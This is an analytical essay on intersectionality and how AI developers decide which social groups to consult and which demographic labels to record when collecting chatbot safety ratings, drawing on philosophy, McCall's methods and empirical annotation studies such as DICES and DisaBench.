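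To illustrate the loss of a shared claim, Gasdaglis and Madva imagine twelve Asian-American women who sue over race-based sexual harassment. The women differ in heritage (Vietnamese or Chinese), class, sexual orientation, and whether they speak a language other than English at home. If the court accepted that every category shapes every other, the defendants could argue that no two of the women had suffered the same discrimination. The women could then not sue as Asian-American women, let alone represent anyone else. Intersectionality, which Crenshaw introduced to help Black women sue, would make it nearly impossible for any group to sue.

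The defendants' argument assumes that people must suffer in exactly the same way to share a claim. If a supervisor made the same remarks about Asian women to all twelve, their class and ancestry might change how the remarks affected them, but not what he did. Gasdaglis and Madva use the defense, which they don't endorse, to show what would follow if intersectionality were a law about all social categories. A company could similarly excuse consulting nobody by arguing that undocumented women differ too much for any of them to speak for the rest.

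### A method instead of a theory

Gasdaglis and Madva accept that the regress defeats intersectionality as a general theory, so they propose treating intersectionality as a "regulative ideal". They take the term from Immanuel Kant, who used it for principles that guide an inquiry without predicting its results. For example, a biologist who knows about cats and dogs should look for a wider class that includes both, such as mammals, and for differences within each, such as those between wolves and coyotes, but doesn't have to assume that every class will divide further.

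In the same way, Gasdaglis and Madva want researchers and activists to treat social categories "as if they are indefinitely mutually informing" in order to expose and fight injustice. The "as if" removes the first step of the regress argument. Whether class changes a finding about Black women becomes an empirical question, and sometimes the answer will be no.

The stated aim also rules out some pointless divisions. Gasdaglis and Madva imagine a scholar who spends a career dividing whiteness into American, Australian and European kinds, then dividing the European kind into Scandinavian, German and so on. The scholar could do this forever without asking whether whiteness benefits men and women differently.

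Studying differences among groups can also lead to one explanation that covers them all, as it did for the four groups in the salary experiment described earlier. The gay Black applicant did not face the salary penalty that the straight Black and gay white applicants did. The researcher, David Pedulla, also measured how threatening and how feminine each applicant seemed. Participants saw the gay Black man as less threatening because they saw him as more feminine, and these perceptions predicted the salary.

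Political movements don't always splinter when they recognize subgroups, either. Gasdaglis and Madva describe research by Veronica Terriquez on undocumented young people in the United States who borrowed the idea of "coming out" from gay activists in the early 2010s and publicly declared their immigration status. Their organizations also set up projects for queer members, who risked homelessness if their families rejected them. Terriquez found tentative signs that these members became more active than their straight peers, and many of them became leaders. This is only one movement, and Terriquez warns that borrowing a strategy won't always help both sides, but the case counts against Ehrenreich's fear that recognizing subgroups divides a movement.

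The main weakness of the regulative ideal is that researchers can find differences only where they look. If nobody has studied undocumented women who don't speak English, the absence of evidence about them means very little. Gasdaglis and Madva criticize social scientists who admit that their generalizations are rough and then carry on regardless. Yet their own view also lets a generalization stand until someone finds an exception. They add a duty to keep looking, and they welcome the endless supply of new questions as productive. That suits a research field better than a company that has to publish its rules next month and can investigate only a few groups before then.

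### Looking at structures instead of identities

Young responded to her dilemma by calling women a "series", a term she took from Jean-Paul Sartre. His example was people waiting for a bus. They may have nothing in common as people, but the bus route and its timetable shape what they all do. They become a group in the fuller sense only if they recognize one another and act together, for instance by complaining about the service. Young argued that the sexual division of labor and the expectation of heterosexuality place women in a series in the same way. A woman can therefore belong to the series without sharing an identity or an experience with other women.

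Young's account addresses the complaint about lost claims better than the complaint about choice. The twelve plaintiffs can share a position at work without having the same experience of it. Undocumented women who have never met, and who would disagree about most things, can still face the same immigration enforcement. But the account doesn't give a developer a way to decide which of the many series a person belongs to should matter.

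Stone (2004), in *Essentialism and Anti-Essentialism in Feminist Philosophy*, argues that Young still tacitly relies on essentialism, the belief that all women share certain features. If the same structures place all women in the series, then all women share that place, and critics can ask whether this is true of every woman. Stone suggests that women belong together because each takes over and reworks earlier ideas of femininity. This forms a history of overlapping links, in which two distant members may have nothing in common.

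Stone's proposal explains how a group can hold together without a common feature, but overlapping links give a developer no obvious place to set a group's boundary. Her objection to Young also matters less for undocumented people than for women in general, because immigration law gives undocumented people a common status, even if it affects them differently.

The philosopher Kong argues that the regress depends on critics' mistaken assumption that an identity such as "Asian" stays the same whatever other identities it is combined with. Only if that were true would adding "Asian" to "woman" pick out a neatly separate group. She argues that what it means to be Asian in the United States changes with relations of power. The identity can carry a stereotype, such as the belief that Asians are patriarchal while white people are progressive about gender. People can also remake it as a source of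 solidarity, as Asian and Black feminists have done together.

Kong is right that the categories aren't fixed, but that alone doesn't stop the regress. Gasdaglis and Madva imagine a woman, Reema, whose interests and experiences change as she gains or loses a job, grows older, moves to a new neighborhood or is the only member of her group in a room. If identities are fluid, a critic can divide Reema as well as the groups she belongs to. Kong's more useful suggestion is to study what power does to people instead of listing what they are.

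The philosopher Sally Haslanger develops a similar idea by separating experience from structure. In *Race, Intersectionality, and Method* (2013), she accepts that she can't split her experience as an affluent white woman into a white part, an affluent part and a female part. But she can still ask how sexism and racism, as social arrangements, affect where people live and what work they do. She points out that Crenshaw wanted an analysis with several dimensions, not an end to analysis.

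Haslanger offers a deliberately simple model in which poker chips represent power. Society gives people different numbers of chips according to their race and gender, then requires them to spend different numbers to move into a new role. A woman who wants to become a chief executive starts with fewer chips than a man and must spend more to get the job. A Black woman starts with fewer still and must spend extra chips for both her race and her gender. In a model like this, a few rules can produce many social positions, so a researcher could study the rules without first listing every position.

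Haslanger warns that power comes in forms that may not be measurable on a single scale. She also admits she doesn't have a full account of how structures interact, and thinks only research in particular settings can provide one. Another difficulty is that structures, like groups, can be divided. A developer could treat immigration law as one structure, or as separate systems for asylum, work and marriage. Even if there are fewer structures than groups, someone still has to decide how finely to divide them.

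### Solidarity instead of a longer list

Carastathis (2008), in *The Invisibility of Privilege*, objects to the image of an intersection itself. If one circle represents race and another represents gender, with Black women where they overlap, the rest of the race circle seems to belong to Black men and the rest of the gender circle to white women. The diagram therefore keeps the assumption that Crenshaw attacked, that Black men are the standard victims of racism and white women the standard victims of sexism, and adding a third circle for class would not remove it.

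Carastathis argues that political identities form through political struggle rather than existing before it. She therefore prefers solidarity to including ever more differences. People who practice solidarity examine how systems of oppression support one another and where they themselves stand in those systems. They commit to changing the systems and side with people whose position they don't share.

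Her approach draws attention to relations between groups, which a list can easily miss. Carastathis quotes the scholar Sherene Razack on professional women and domestic workers, whose positions depend on each other. A company could consult each group separately about advice on domestic work and never ask about the employment relationship between some of the professional women and some of the domestic workers.

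Solidarity also removes the need for a complete list, since people can support a struggle without belonging to the group at its center. But they still have to choose which struggles to support, and they can't do so sensibly without hearing from the people involved. A company faces a further problem because it serves people on several sides of a dispute. It could easily side with undocumented women against violent husbands, but would find it much harder to adopt the women's view of immigration law.

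### Keeping the larger categories

The regress seems most damaging if each new division replaces the category above it. Lawford-Smith and Phelan (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Intersectionality Revisited*, argue that it shouldn't. They want feminists to be able to talk about sex alone, sex and race together, and sex, race and class together. They mainly argue against the philosopher Sara Bernstein, who argued that the combined category comes first, so that being a Black woman helps explain both being Black and being a woman.

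Lawford-Smith and Phelan reply that if the oppression of Black women is more than the sum of racism and sexism, nobody can work backward from it to find out what sexism alone does. If Bernstein instead counted everything that happens to each smaller group of women as part of the oppression of women, she would include a lot that has little to do with being women. To leave that out, she would already need to know what it is to be oppressed as a woman, so the larger category of women would have to come first after all.

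This is a good reply to the objection that shared claims would be lost. The twelve plaintiffs could sue as women, as Asian Americans or as Asian-American women, depending on what happened to them. Crenshaw wanted Black women to have the same choice.

Lawford-Smith and Phelan are less convincing about when a combined category is worth adding. They distinguish oppression from one source, oppression that is the sum of several sources, and oppression that exceeds that sum. They accept an example from the documentary *On the Record*, in which Black women accuse the music executive Russell Simmons of rape or sexual assault. Several of the women had hesitated to speak because they feared reinforcing stereotypes about Black men, a conflict that neither racism nor sexism would produce alone.

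However, they dismiss another example, from Crenshaw. Racism and the poverty it caused pushed many Black women into paid work outside the home, so they could not live up to an ideal of delicate femininity. Lawford-Smith and Phelan call this a simple sum of racism and sexism. But racism changed how the sexist ideal affected these women, which is what people usually mean by an interaction. Lawford-Smith and Phelan concede that it isn't entirely clear how to tell a sum from something more. A test that counted only harms greater than the sum would also miss the American wage gaps, where the effects interact but the combined harm is smaller than the sum.

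They also argue that if most of women's oppression has a single source or is just the sum of separate oppressions, feminism has no reason to put combined categories first. They don't estimate how much of it fits either description. Their argument therefore gives a developer a good reason to keep "women" and "undocumented people" as categories, but not to assume that consulting each group separately will be enough.

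### Whether only individuals should count

Individualists may welcome the regress because it seems to end with the individual, where they think everyone should have started. Their strongest argument is moral. Only persons can suffer or flourish, and a group has no pain apart from its members' pain. Any group label misdescribes some of the people it covers, and treating a person according to a group average is unfair even when the average is accurate. Smaller groups reduce the error but never remove it. They conclude that a developer should stop consulting groups and try to do right by each user.

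Gasdaglis and Madva answer that the regress doesn't stop at the individual, because Reema's circumstances also vary from one time and place to another. If variation within a group is a reason to abandon it as a unit of analysis, variation within Reema's life is a reason to abandon her as one too. An individualist can fairly respond that Reema at 20 and Reema at 60 are one person with one life to live, and that a group isn't one person in that way. But this response relies on a moral belief about persons, which someone can hold without relying on the regress argument and while still using groups to explain what happens to people.

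Individualists need groups for that purpose, as an example in Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) shows. All the white families in a town privately agree not to hire, sell to or share a room with the one Black family, and they shun any white person who refuses to take part. No law requires this, and each refusal, taken alone, is just a family exercising its freedom to choose its company. An observer has to mention race to explain why everybody refuses the same family. The individualist is right that the family's members are the ones who suffer, but they suffer because of a pattern that exists only between groups.

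A pattern can also survive a change in the individuals who carry it out. Lawford-Smith and Phelan borrow a soccer example from the political theorists Christian List and Kai Spiekermann. A country wins the World Cup because its team won the match, and it would have won even if different players had made the same moves. Similarly, if police in a city report undocumented callers to immigration authorities, an undocumented woman who calls about her husband is in danger whichever officer answers. She may not know this, so a chatbot that only asked what she wanted could miss the danger. Other undocumented women, or people who have worked with them, are more likely to know about it. A developer can therefore give every person equal moral weight and still have good reason to consult a group.

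### Three places to stop

These replies suggest three rules for when to stop dividing, based on evidence of a distinct harm, a shared structure, or differences that matter to the purpose at hand. For example, a company writing rules for how its chatbot answers questions about immigration might plan to consult a panel of immigrants and a panel of women. It would then have to decide whether to consult undocumented women separately as well.

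The evidence rule follows from the regulative ideal and from Lawford-Smith and Phelan's demand for proof. Under this rule, the company should consult undocumented women separately about domestic violence, because Crenshaw documented that fear of deportation kept some of them from reporting abuse. It would not need to consult them separately about replacing a lost birth certificate unless someone showed that the advice affected them differently.

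The company would have to judge how much evidence is enough and what kind to accept. Women who are afraid to call the police will rarely appear in police records, so official statistics may be least complete where the harm is worst. A company that insisted on statistics might see no reason to consult these women, even though the testimony of shelter workers would give it a strong reason to do so.

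Under the structural rule, which comes from Young and Haslanger, the company would look for people in the same position, in this case people who face both immigration enforcement and dependence on a violent partner. The answer is again yes, but the group has a different boundary. It might include a woman whose legal immigration status depends on staying married, and it might leave out, for this topic, an undocumented woman who lives alone. The company would have to judge which structures matter and how finely to divide them, since immigrants from different countries may face different rules.

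Haslanger also judges a division by whether it matters "for the purposes at hand". Scientists once defined atoms as indivisible, but when they learned that atoms have parts, they kept the category because it still mattered in chemistry. People who stopped believing in supernatural powers had no similar reason to keep the category of witches.

If the company only wants its chatbot to state the law correctly, it could rely mostly on immigration lawyers and skip the separate consultation. If it wants the chatbot to give advice that women can safely follow, it needs to hear from undocumented women about what happens when they try. The rule doesn't specify which purpose to choose, and Haslanger openly lets political aims guide which distinctions she draws. A company whose purpose was to reduce complaints could ignore undocumented women almost entirely, because people who fear deportation are unlikely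 to complain.

The rules work better together than alone. The company could first state its purpose, then use what it knows about structures to decide which groups to investigate, and then use evidence to decide which of them to consult separately. Suppose it wants the chatbot to help a woman find somewhere safe to sleep tonight. Immigration enforcement, money and language could all stand in her way. Crenshaw's evidence about shelters that required English gives the company a reason to consult undocumented women who don't speak English. The company has no comparable evidence yet for dividing these women by age, although it would still have to decide how hard to look for it.

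## Three ways to treat social categories in AI datasets

After deciding whom to consult, a developer still has to record what those people think. Suppose a company collects 300 chatbot replies to people who describe violence at home and pays annotators to mark each reply safe or unsafe. A basic table of the results has columns for the user's question, the reply, the annotator's ID number and the rating, but nothing about who the annotators are. The company could add columns for sex and immigration status, but somebody would have to choose the answer options, and an undocumented annotator might not want to answer.

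Social scientists who study intersectionality had faced similar choices. In *The Complexity of Intersectionality* (2005), the sociologist Leslie McCall complained that they had written little about how to do such research. They tended to reject methods that seemed too simple for the subject, and she thought this limited what they could find out. She described three ways researchers treat categories. Anticategorical work questions the categories themselves. Intercategorical work uses them provisionally to compare inequality across many groups. Intracategorical work studies one neglected group in depth. McCall warned that some research fits none of the three and some fits more than one.

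### Questioning the categories

Anticategorical researchers think fixed categories are "simplifying social fictions" because social life is too varied and changeable to fit them. In McCall's summary of their reasoning, categories create boundaries that exclude people, and exclusion leads to inequality. Taking a category apart might therefore weaken the inequality that depends on it. Historians trace how a category came about, literary scholars look for places where a text undermines its own distinctions, and anthropologists write ethnographies in which they question their own authority to speak for others. In McCall's main example, gender, scholars who asked what separates men from women ended up with countless genders, and one counted five sexes.

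In *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination*, Sasha Costanza-Chock, a media scholar who is nonbinary and transgender, describes how a fixed category affected them at airport security in Detroit in June 2017. As each passenger entered the body scanner, an officer pressed a button for male or female. The software compared the passenger's body with a statistical norm for that sex and highlighted anything that differed. It flagged Costanza-Chock's groin if the officer pressed "female" and their chest if the officer pressed "male". Either way, an officer then had to search them by hand, and the rules for choosing that officer also assumed that every passenger was male or female.

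An audit that compared alarm rates for men and women could easily have missed the problem. If the auditor used the button's two options, transgender and nonbinary passengers would be spread across both groups and would be too few to change either average much. Better data on typical male and female bodies wouldn't have helped these passengers.

In March 2022 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) announced that it had $18.6 million to finish and install a gender-neutral version of the software. On its *Transgender/Non-Binary/Gender Nonconforming* page, TSA describes the scanners as having "historically" worked with male and female inputs. If the scanners can find weapons without the button, the category was unnecessary for that purpose. But removing the button doesn't prove that transgender passengers now set off fewer alarms. To find out, someone would have to record which passengers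 are transgender, at least for a study.

To apply this approach to the safety ratings, the company would ask annotators to describe their situation in their own words before showing them any options. The table would have columns for that description, the options the annotator rejected, and the reasons. The company would also log who wrote each option and when it changed. It would then report on the labels instead of the people. Suppose 30 of 200 annotators could not choose between "documented" and "undocumented" because they had pending asylum claims, expired visas, or a legal status that depended on staying married. The company could replace the question about status with one about risk, such as whether calling the police could get anyone in the household deported. It should also reconsider the word "safe", which doesn't specify the danger.

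This work would not reveal how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice or who receives most of it. If the company dropped every column it had doubts about, it could no longer detect disparities. McCall cites feminists of color who similarly criticized scholars who deconstruct categories. Racism still divides people into groups after a scholar has shown that race has no fixed meaning, and someone has to study its effects.

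### Comparing many groups

McCall developed her version of the intercategorical approach to study American wages. From the late 1970s the gap between rich and poor grew while the gap between men and women shrank, so many people thought men were losing from the new economy and women were gaining. McCall wanted to know whether this was true of all women. She compared every group formed by her chosen categories, including the advantaged ones. She left open whether the groups would differ, since a gap might have closed or the broad categories might describe it well enough.

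McCall found that the wage gap between men and women varied across cities in ways a single national figure would have hidden. In Detroit in 1989, the gap was larger than the average for American cities, but among college graduates it was smaller than average. Dallas had the opposite pattern. She connected these patterns to local economies and thought they called for different policies. She suggested affirmative action and equal pay for jobs of comparable worth in regions that had lost their industry, like Detroit, and campaigns for higher minimum wages in places like Dallas.

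The approach depends on the available categories, which for McCall were those in the census. It also forces researchers to leave things out. If they divide Latinos into Cubans, Mexicans and Puerto Ricans, they may have to simplify class or gender to keep the comparison readable.

In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022), Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky tested how such choices affect an AI system. They trained models on 2018 census data from California to predict, for example, a person's income or travel time to work. In one experiment they labeled Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders as one group, as two, or as more than ten, including Hmong, Cambodian and Asian Indian people. They always tested the models on the most detailed groups, whichever labels they had used in training. Among the people in each group who actually had the favorable outcome, they averaged the probability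 the model had given to that outcome. They then measured the largest difference between any two groups' averages.

The most detailed labels didn't always produce the smallest difference. On the travel data the best result, a difference of about 3 percentage points, came from an algorithm trained with only two groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may learn the quirks of a small group's few examples, or that some groups are similar enough to benefit from sharing a label. They recommend choosing the training labels using both experiment and knowledge of the setting, but testing on the most detailed groups available. Even their most detailed labels left out any Asian or Pacific Islander group with fewer than 300 people in the data.

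Wang and colleagues also examined the census category "Other". In 2000, 97 percent of people who chose it as their race also said they were Hispanic, so for most of them "Other" stood for a real group that the race question had not named. The researchers tried keeping these people as a separate group, moving each of them to the racial group of the most similar person, and leaving them out of training. Keeping them separate often worked best for predicting employment, but not always for income. The researchers also considered more than accuracy, warning that software that reassigns people automatically could put a nonbinary person in a gender that the person rejects.

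For the safety ratings, an intercategorical table would put the annotator's sex and immigration status, chosen from fixed lists, beside each rating. The company would report how often each combined group marked a reply unsafe, along with the number of annotators and a margin of error. Suppose the replies that recommend calling the police get these results:

| Annotators | Replies marked unsafe |
|---|---|
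| Citizen men | 8% |
| Citizen women | 10% |
| Undocumented men | 30% |
| Undocumented women | 45% |

Immigration status makes a difference of 22 points among men and 35 among women, so the company could not have predicted the last figure by adding separate effects of sex and status. It could delay the chatbot's release, change the advice for users who mention their immigration status, and repeat the test. But the table doesn't show what the undocumented women fear or what the chatbot should tell them instead. Asking them would also be risky, because immigration authorities could obtain a list of undocumented annotators. The company might ask a shelter to recruit the women without sharing their names.

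### Studying one group in depth

Intersectionality began with intracategorical work. Researchers used personal narratives, interviews and case studies, including Crenshaw's work on domestic violence, to study groups that earlier research had overlooked, such as Black women. These methods stay manageable because they take only one group from each category. In McCall's example, a study of the life of an Arab American, middle-class, heterosexual woman may reveal a lot about how Arab women experience race, but much less about how Arab men do. McCall also noticed that such studies often describe the variety within their chosen group while treating the comparison group as uniform.

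Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), in *DisaBench*, used a similar approach to test chatbots for harms to disabled people. The team, from Microsoft, held five online workshops with more than 100 disabled people, which helped it to define twelve kinds of harm. Disabled contributors could veto any proposed category that the people affected would not recognize as harmful. The team then put 175 prompts to three language models and had annotators with disabilities judge the 525 replies. Besides the ratings of the replies, the annotators recorded seven things about each prompt:

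- the type of disability
- whether it concerned an individual or a group
- the parts of the world where it applied
- how harmful it was, from 1 to 5
- how urgently someone would need to respond
- the possible legal consequences
- the possible harm to a person

Some of the harms came from ordinary questions. Kim and colleagues describe a blind user who asks how to cook an egg and is told to touch the hot pan, and someone afraid to leave the house who asks what could go wrong outside and gets a long list. Two automated moderation tools caught only 1 and 2 percent of the replies that the annotators judged harmful. Harm also varied by disability, with a final rate of 37.3 percent for prompts about vision and 17.5 percent for those about neurodiversity and learning.

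Two annotators judged each of the 525 replies and disagreed about 143. They agreed least on whether a reply was pitying or ignored a relevant disability. A fifth person, who had experience testing AI systems but no experience of disability, settled these cases and marked 57 of the replies harmful, almost half of the 124 that were finally labelled harmful. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this person flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the category. The project therefore gave the deciding vote to someone who lacked the experience it was designed to draw on. It also had no deaf annotators, although hearing was one of the areas it covered.

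*DisaBench* doesn't fit McCall's description perfectly. It studies disability in depth, but it leaves combinations with race, gender or class for later work, and its comparison of disability types is intercategorical. A project that asks a community for data isn't necessarily intracategorical. In *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)*, Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues (2025) collected 4,789 stereotypes from 83 people in 15 countries. Their dataset covers 120 identities, so it is useful for comparing many groups but not for understanding any one in depth.

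To study one group through the safety ratings, the company might work with shelters to recruit 25 undocumented women who have experienced domestic violence. Next to each rating, the table would have columns for the woman's reasons, what she thinks would happen if she followed the advice, what would change her mind, and how she would reword the reply. The company would report the kinds of harm the women described and where they disagreed. Some might call the police in a city that doesn't share information with immigration authorities, while others might refuse to call in any city because they depend on their husband's income. The company could then add "exposes the user to immigration enforcement" to its list of harms, write new test questions and improve the replies. It still wouldn't know how common the harm is or whether undocumented men face it too.

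### A review of 30 papers on AI fairness

AI researchers who invoke intersectionality mostly compare groups. In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) searched Google Scholar for "intersectionality machine learning" and selected 30 papers from AI conferences, journals and books. They checked the papers for six themes that Collins and the sociologist Sirma Bilge consider central to intersectionality, asking three or four questions about each theme. A paper counted as engaging with a theme if it answered at least one of these questions, even implicitly.

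| Theme | Papers that engaged with it |
|---|---|
| Complexity | 97% |
| Social inequality | 83% |
| Social justice | 83% |
| Relations between social structures, groups and research choices | 60% |
| Social context | 57% |
| Power | 53% |

The low bar inflates the figure for power. When Ovalle and colleagues required answers to three questions instead of one, the share of papers that engaged with relations fell from 60 to 7 percent. The figures are uncertain because only 11 of the papers had three assessors and some had just one. The sample also covers only the part of the field that a researcher could easily find by 2023.

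Ovalle and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed reduced intersectionality to fairness between subgroups, though they give no percentage. One paper combined ethnicity and marital status into one variable, "EthnicMarital", to measure what it called intersectional fairness. Another mentioned "interlocking systems of power and oppression" in its abstract but didn't discuss power again. Papers that did discuss power often attributed it to the AI system, and so left out the people who decide what the system is for.

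Ignoring power can lead a developer to the wrong remedy. If the company learns only that 45 percent of undocumented women's ratings are "unsafe", it might treat this as a difference in taste and make the chatbot mention the police less often to everyone. If it asks why, it may learn that local police report callers to immigration authorities. It could then warn the people at risk and still tell other users to call. McCall compared groups and then studied the local economies behind the gaps she found, whereas a table of error rates by subgroup shows only the gaps.

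That half is still necessary, and Ovalle and colleagues write that they "do not reject subgroup fairness outright". Interviews with one group can uncover a harm, but showing that the group suffers it more than others requires a comparison. *ABLEIST* (2025) applied eight measures of bias to hiring conversations written by language models. The harms were worse for disabled candidates who also belonged to other marginalized groups, and existing safety tools detected none of these harms. Ovalle and colleagues class *Gender Shades* as a study of intersecting subgroups, not of intersectionality, but the companies it named later reduced the errors it had exposed. McCall would probably count such comparisons as intersectional research, because she wrote her article partly to win them a place in the field.

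### Combining the approaches

One project can use all three approaches. McCall began with ordinary categories but came to doubt that general measures such as family income could represent inequality as a whole, and she described this doubt as anticategorical in spirit. Costanza-Chock criticizes the scanner's two categories but, in the same essay, calls for intersectional audits, which need categories.

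Tattle, a civic technology group in India, has combined these approaches in practice. Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor followed the group's work for eight months for *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026), and one of the three also took part in it. Contributors to a list of more than 650 abusive terms pointed out that some insults aimed at women also demean sex work as a job, and suggested adding "profession" to labels that already included gender, caste and religion. For a set of 2,000 Hindi prompts that test chatbots, 23 contributors, including social workers, journalists and psychologists, argued for replacing the heading "sex-related crimes" with "sexual violence". In both projects, people with close knowledge of a harm changed the categories that others would later use to count it.

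The company with the safety ratings could therefore start by interviewing undocumented women, use what they say to revise the labels, and then compare ratings across many groups. If the comparison showed an unexpected gap, such as a high rate of unsafe ratings among men on temporary work visas, it could interview those men next. If the company doesn't already know whom to interview first, it should begin with a rough comparison using ordinary categories, provided it treats them as temporary.

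In-depth work is also expensive to repeat for every group. Tattle paid contributors to its Hindi prompts about $13.50 an hour, roughly ten times the usual rate in India. Its funder accepted the project only as a pilot, and Tattle thought it was unlikely to get funding for larger datasets made the same way.

Changing the labels partway through also makes results harder to compare. If the company replaces immigration status with a question about the risk of deportation, it can no longer compare its new results directly with earlier ratings or government statistics. It can reduce the problem by asking some annotators both questions for a while and by keeping detailed answers where it can do so safely. It needs those details to divide a broad group later, and it can still merge them when it wants broader groups.

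## What demographic labels in alignment data capture

A company that stores each annotator's sex, race and age with their ratings can use those labels to check whether it has heard from the people most likely to object to a chatbot's replies, if the labels predict how people judge them. If they predict almost nothing, a panel balanced by sex and race may hold no wider a range of opinion than a random one. Researchers have tested how well the labels predict judgments, using hundreds of thousands of ratings, and their results seem to conflict.

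### Three datasets and their labels

Three public datasets record people's judgments of chatbot replies along with demographic details about those people. In PRISM (2024), participants talked to 21 language models and scored the replies. In DICES (2023), people in the United States and India rated conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In Community Alignment (2025), people in five countries chose among alternative replies.

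| Dataset | People | Labels for each person |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, countries of birth and residence |
| DICES | 252 after quality checks | Age group, gender, race or ethnicity, education, country |
| Community Alignment | More than 3,000 | Age, gender, ethnicity, education, political leaning, country |

None of the three records immigration status, so a developer could not use them to learn how undocumented women rate advice to call the police. Each person's labels also stay the same whatever that person is judging. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) criticize this in *Label from Somewhere*, because someone may judge one text mainly as a woman and another mainly as a member of an ethnic minority.

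### What race and gender added to safety ratings

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large test of whether demographic labels explain how people rate a chatbot's safety. In the study, 252 raters judged 1,340 conversations, with 60 to 104 people rating each one. Each rater answered 16 to 24 questions about the chatbot's last reply, and a single answer of "unsafe" made the overall rating unsafe.

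In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully offered to wait. Of 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe. The share was 70 percent among the 23 Black raters and 36 percent among the 25 White raters. A company that relied on a majority vote of only the White raters would not have marked the reply unsafe.

A raw comparison like this can mislead, because the same people rate many conversations. A few Black raters who were strict about everything could create what looks like a racial pattern. Homan and colleagues therefore used multilevel models, which estimate how strict each rater is and how risky each conversation is, along with the effects of the labels:

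tendency to say "unsafe" = general level + rater's strictness + conversation's risk + effects of race, gender, age and education

The intersectional version adds terms that combine race with each of the other labels, so being a woman can have a different effect for South Asian raters than for White raters. The model gives a range of plausible values for every effect, and the range is wide when a group is small.

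Race alone made no clear difference to the ratings, but race and gender together did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either sex to rate a conversation as something other than safe. East Asian women were 53.5 percent less likely than White men to rate a conversation as unsafe. A single category of "Asian women" would have combined two groups that differed from White raters in opposite directions.

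This evidence is weaker than it appears. The study had only 24 Asian raters outside the South Asian category, counting both men and women. Its models also didn't include the rater's country, so some of the South Asian effect may come from living in India. Age also had an effect, but the paper describes its direction inconsistently.

Ten raters identified as Indigenous, a group that Homan and colleagues believe nobody had studied in this way before. The estimated chance that an Indigenous rater would call a conversation unsafe rose from 20 percent for benign conversations to 53 percent for the most harmful ones, while for White raters the difference was 11 points. There is much weaker evidence that Indigenous raters with no more than a high school education were about three times as likely as White raters to say "unsafe", because the plausible values ran from 0.79 to 15.71 times, a range that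 includes no difference. The Indigenous category combined Native Hawaiians, Alaska Natives and Indigenous Mexicans, partly to protect raters' privacy.

The analysis excludes 44 raters who did not report their race and 31 whom the researchers removed as unreliable. One warning sign was disagreeing with other raters unusually often. The researchers checked suspicious cases by hand, but they could still have removed someone who saw a danger that the others missed.

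The combined terms barely improved prediction. By one common measure, the models with and without them each explained 60.4 percent of the variation in ratings. A model with no demographic labels, only estimates for individual raters and conversations, explained 58.8 percent. Other measures of fit improved slightly, and Homan and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of demographic model predicted about equally well. They prefer the intersectional one because it shows how the labels interact. That is a fair reason, since an effect can be large for East Asian women and still change few of the 101,286 ratings. But it gives developers more reason to look for differences between combined groups than to expect combined labels to improve predictions.

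### Individuals and name tags

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could learn to predict a person's ratings from that person's demographic labels. It combined five datasets in which 2,614 annotators had given 147,297 ratings of texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment or safety (the safety ratings came from DICES). The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, to produce a rating in much the same way as a reward model produces a score. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the annotator's demographic details (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

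The four labels slightly improved predictions for new texts rated by annotators who were in the training data. The annotators' ID numbers improved these predictions much more, and adding the labels to the IDs brought no substantial further gain. The labels hardly helped predict ratings by annotators who were not in the training data.

To explain the difference, Orlikowski and colleagues separated annotators with a unique combination of labels from those with a common one. The labels helped mainly with the unique annotators. Suppose only one annotator is a Native American man over 65 with a doctorate. A model can use his four labels to identify him and learn that he is strict, without learning anything about Native Americans, older men or people with doctorates. It would then probably be wrong about another man with the same labels.

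Finer categories make this mistake easier, because each new label leaves more people in a group of one. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) counts 177 combinations of gender, race, age, occupation and education among the 262 annotators in the offensiveness data, so at least 92 annotators must have a combination that no one else has. A developer could add labels, see its predictions improve and conclude that it had found important social groups when it had only identified individuals. To learn whether "Black women over 40" is a useful category, the developer has to test its model on Black women over 40 who supplied none of the training data.

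The results with ID numbers also show that people rate consistently enough for a model to learn their habits. With IDs, the models better predicted how annotators would split over contested texts, which would be unlikely if the disagreements were mostly careless clicking. These four labels describe the real differences between people poorly.

Orlikowski and colleagues used only American annotators and mostly tested one small model from 2024. They also had to leave out politics and religion because not all five datasets recorded them. A larger model with richer labels might do better with unfamiliar people.

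### Why other studies find a demographic signal

In some later studies, ethnicity and gender matter more. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, looked for polarization in four datasets of toxicity, hate speech and safety ratings, including both parts of DICES. Ratings are polarized when they cluster around more than one point on the scale. The researchers compared polarization within each demographic group to polarization in random groups of the same size. Ethnicity made a statistically significant difference in three datasets and gender in two, but in DICES no effect was larger than 0.133 on a scale from −1 to 1.

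Even a large difference between groups can fail to help much in predicting individual ratings. In the lynching conversation, which Homan and colleagues picked to illustrate disagreement, 25 of the 48 Black and White raters called the reply unsafe, with a gap of 34 points between the two groups. Guessing "unsafe" for every rater would be right 52 percent of the time. Guessing "unsafe" for the Black raters and "not unsafe" for the White raters would be right for about 32 of the 48, or 67 percent, which still leaves a third of the guesses wrong.

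Results also depend on what people are rating. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analyzed four datasets of harmful language, using the annotators' characteristics and more than 300 features of each text's wording. In two of the datasets, no characteristic mattered by itself, but some mattered in combination. Older conservatives gave lower hate speech ratings than younger conservatives, while among liberals the pattern was reversed. Other effects appeared only with certain words. For example, women seemed to rate texts with slurs about prostitution more severely. A test that pools all of a chatbot's conversations could therefore miss a large difference in the few that concern a particular group.

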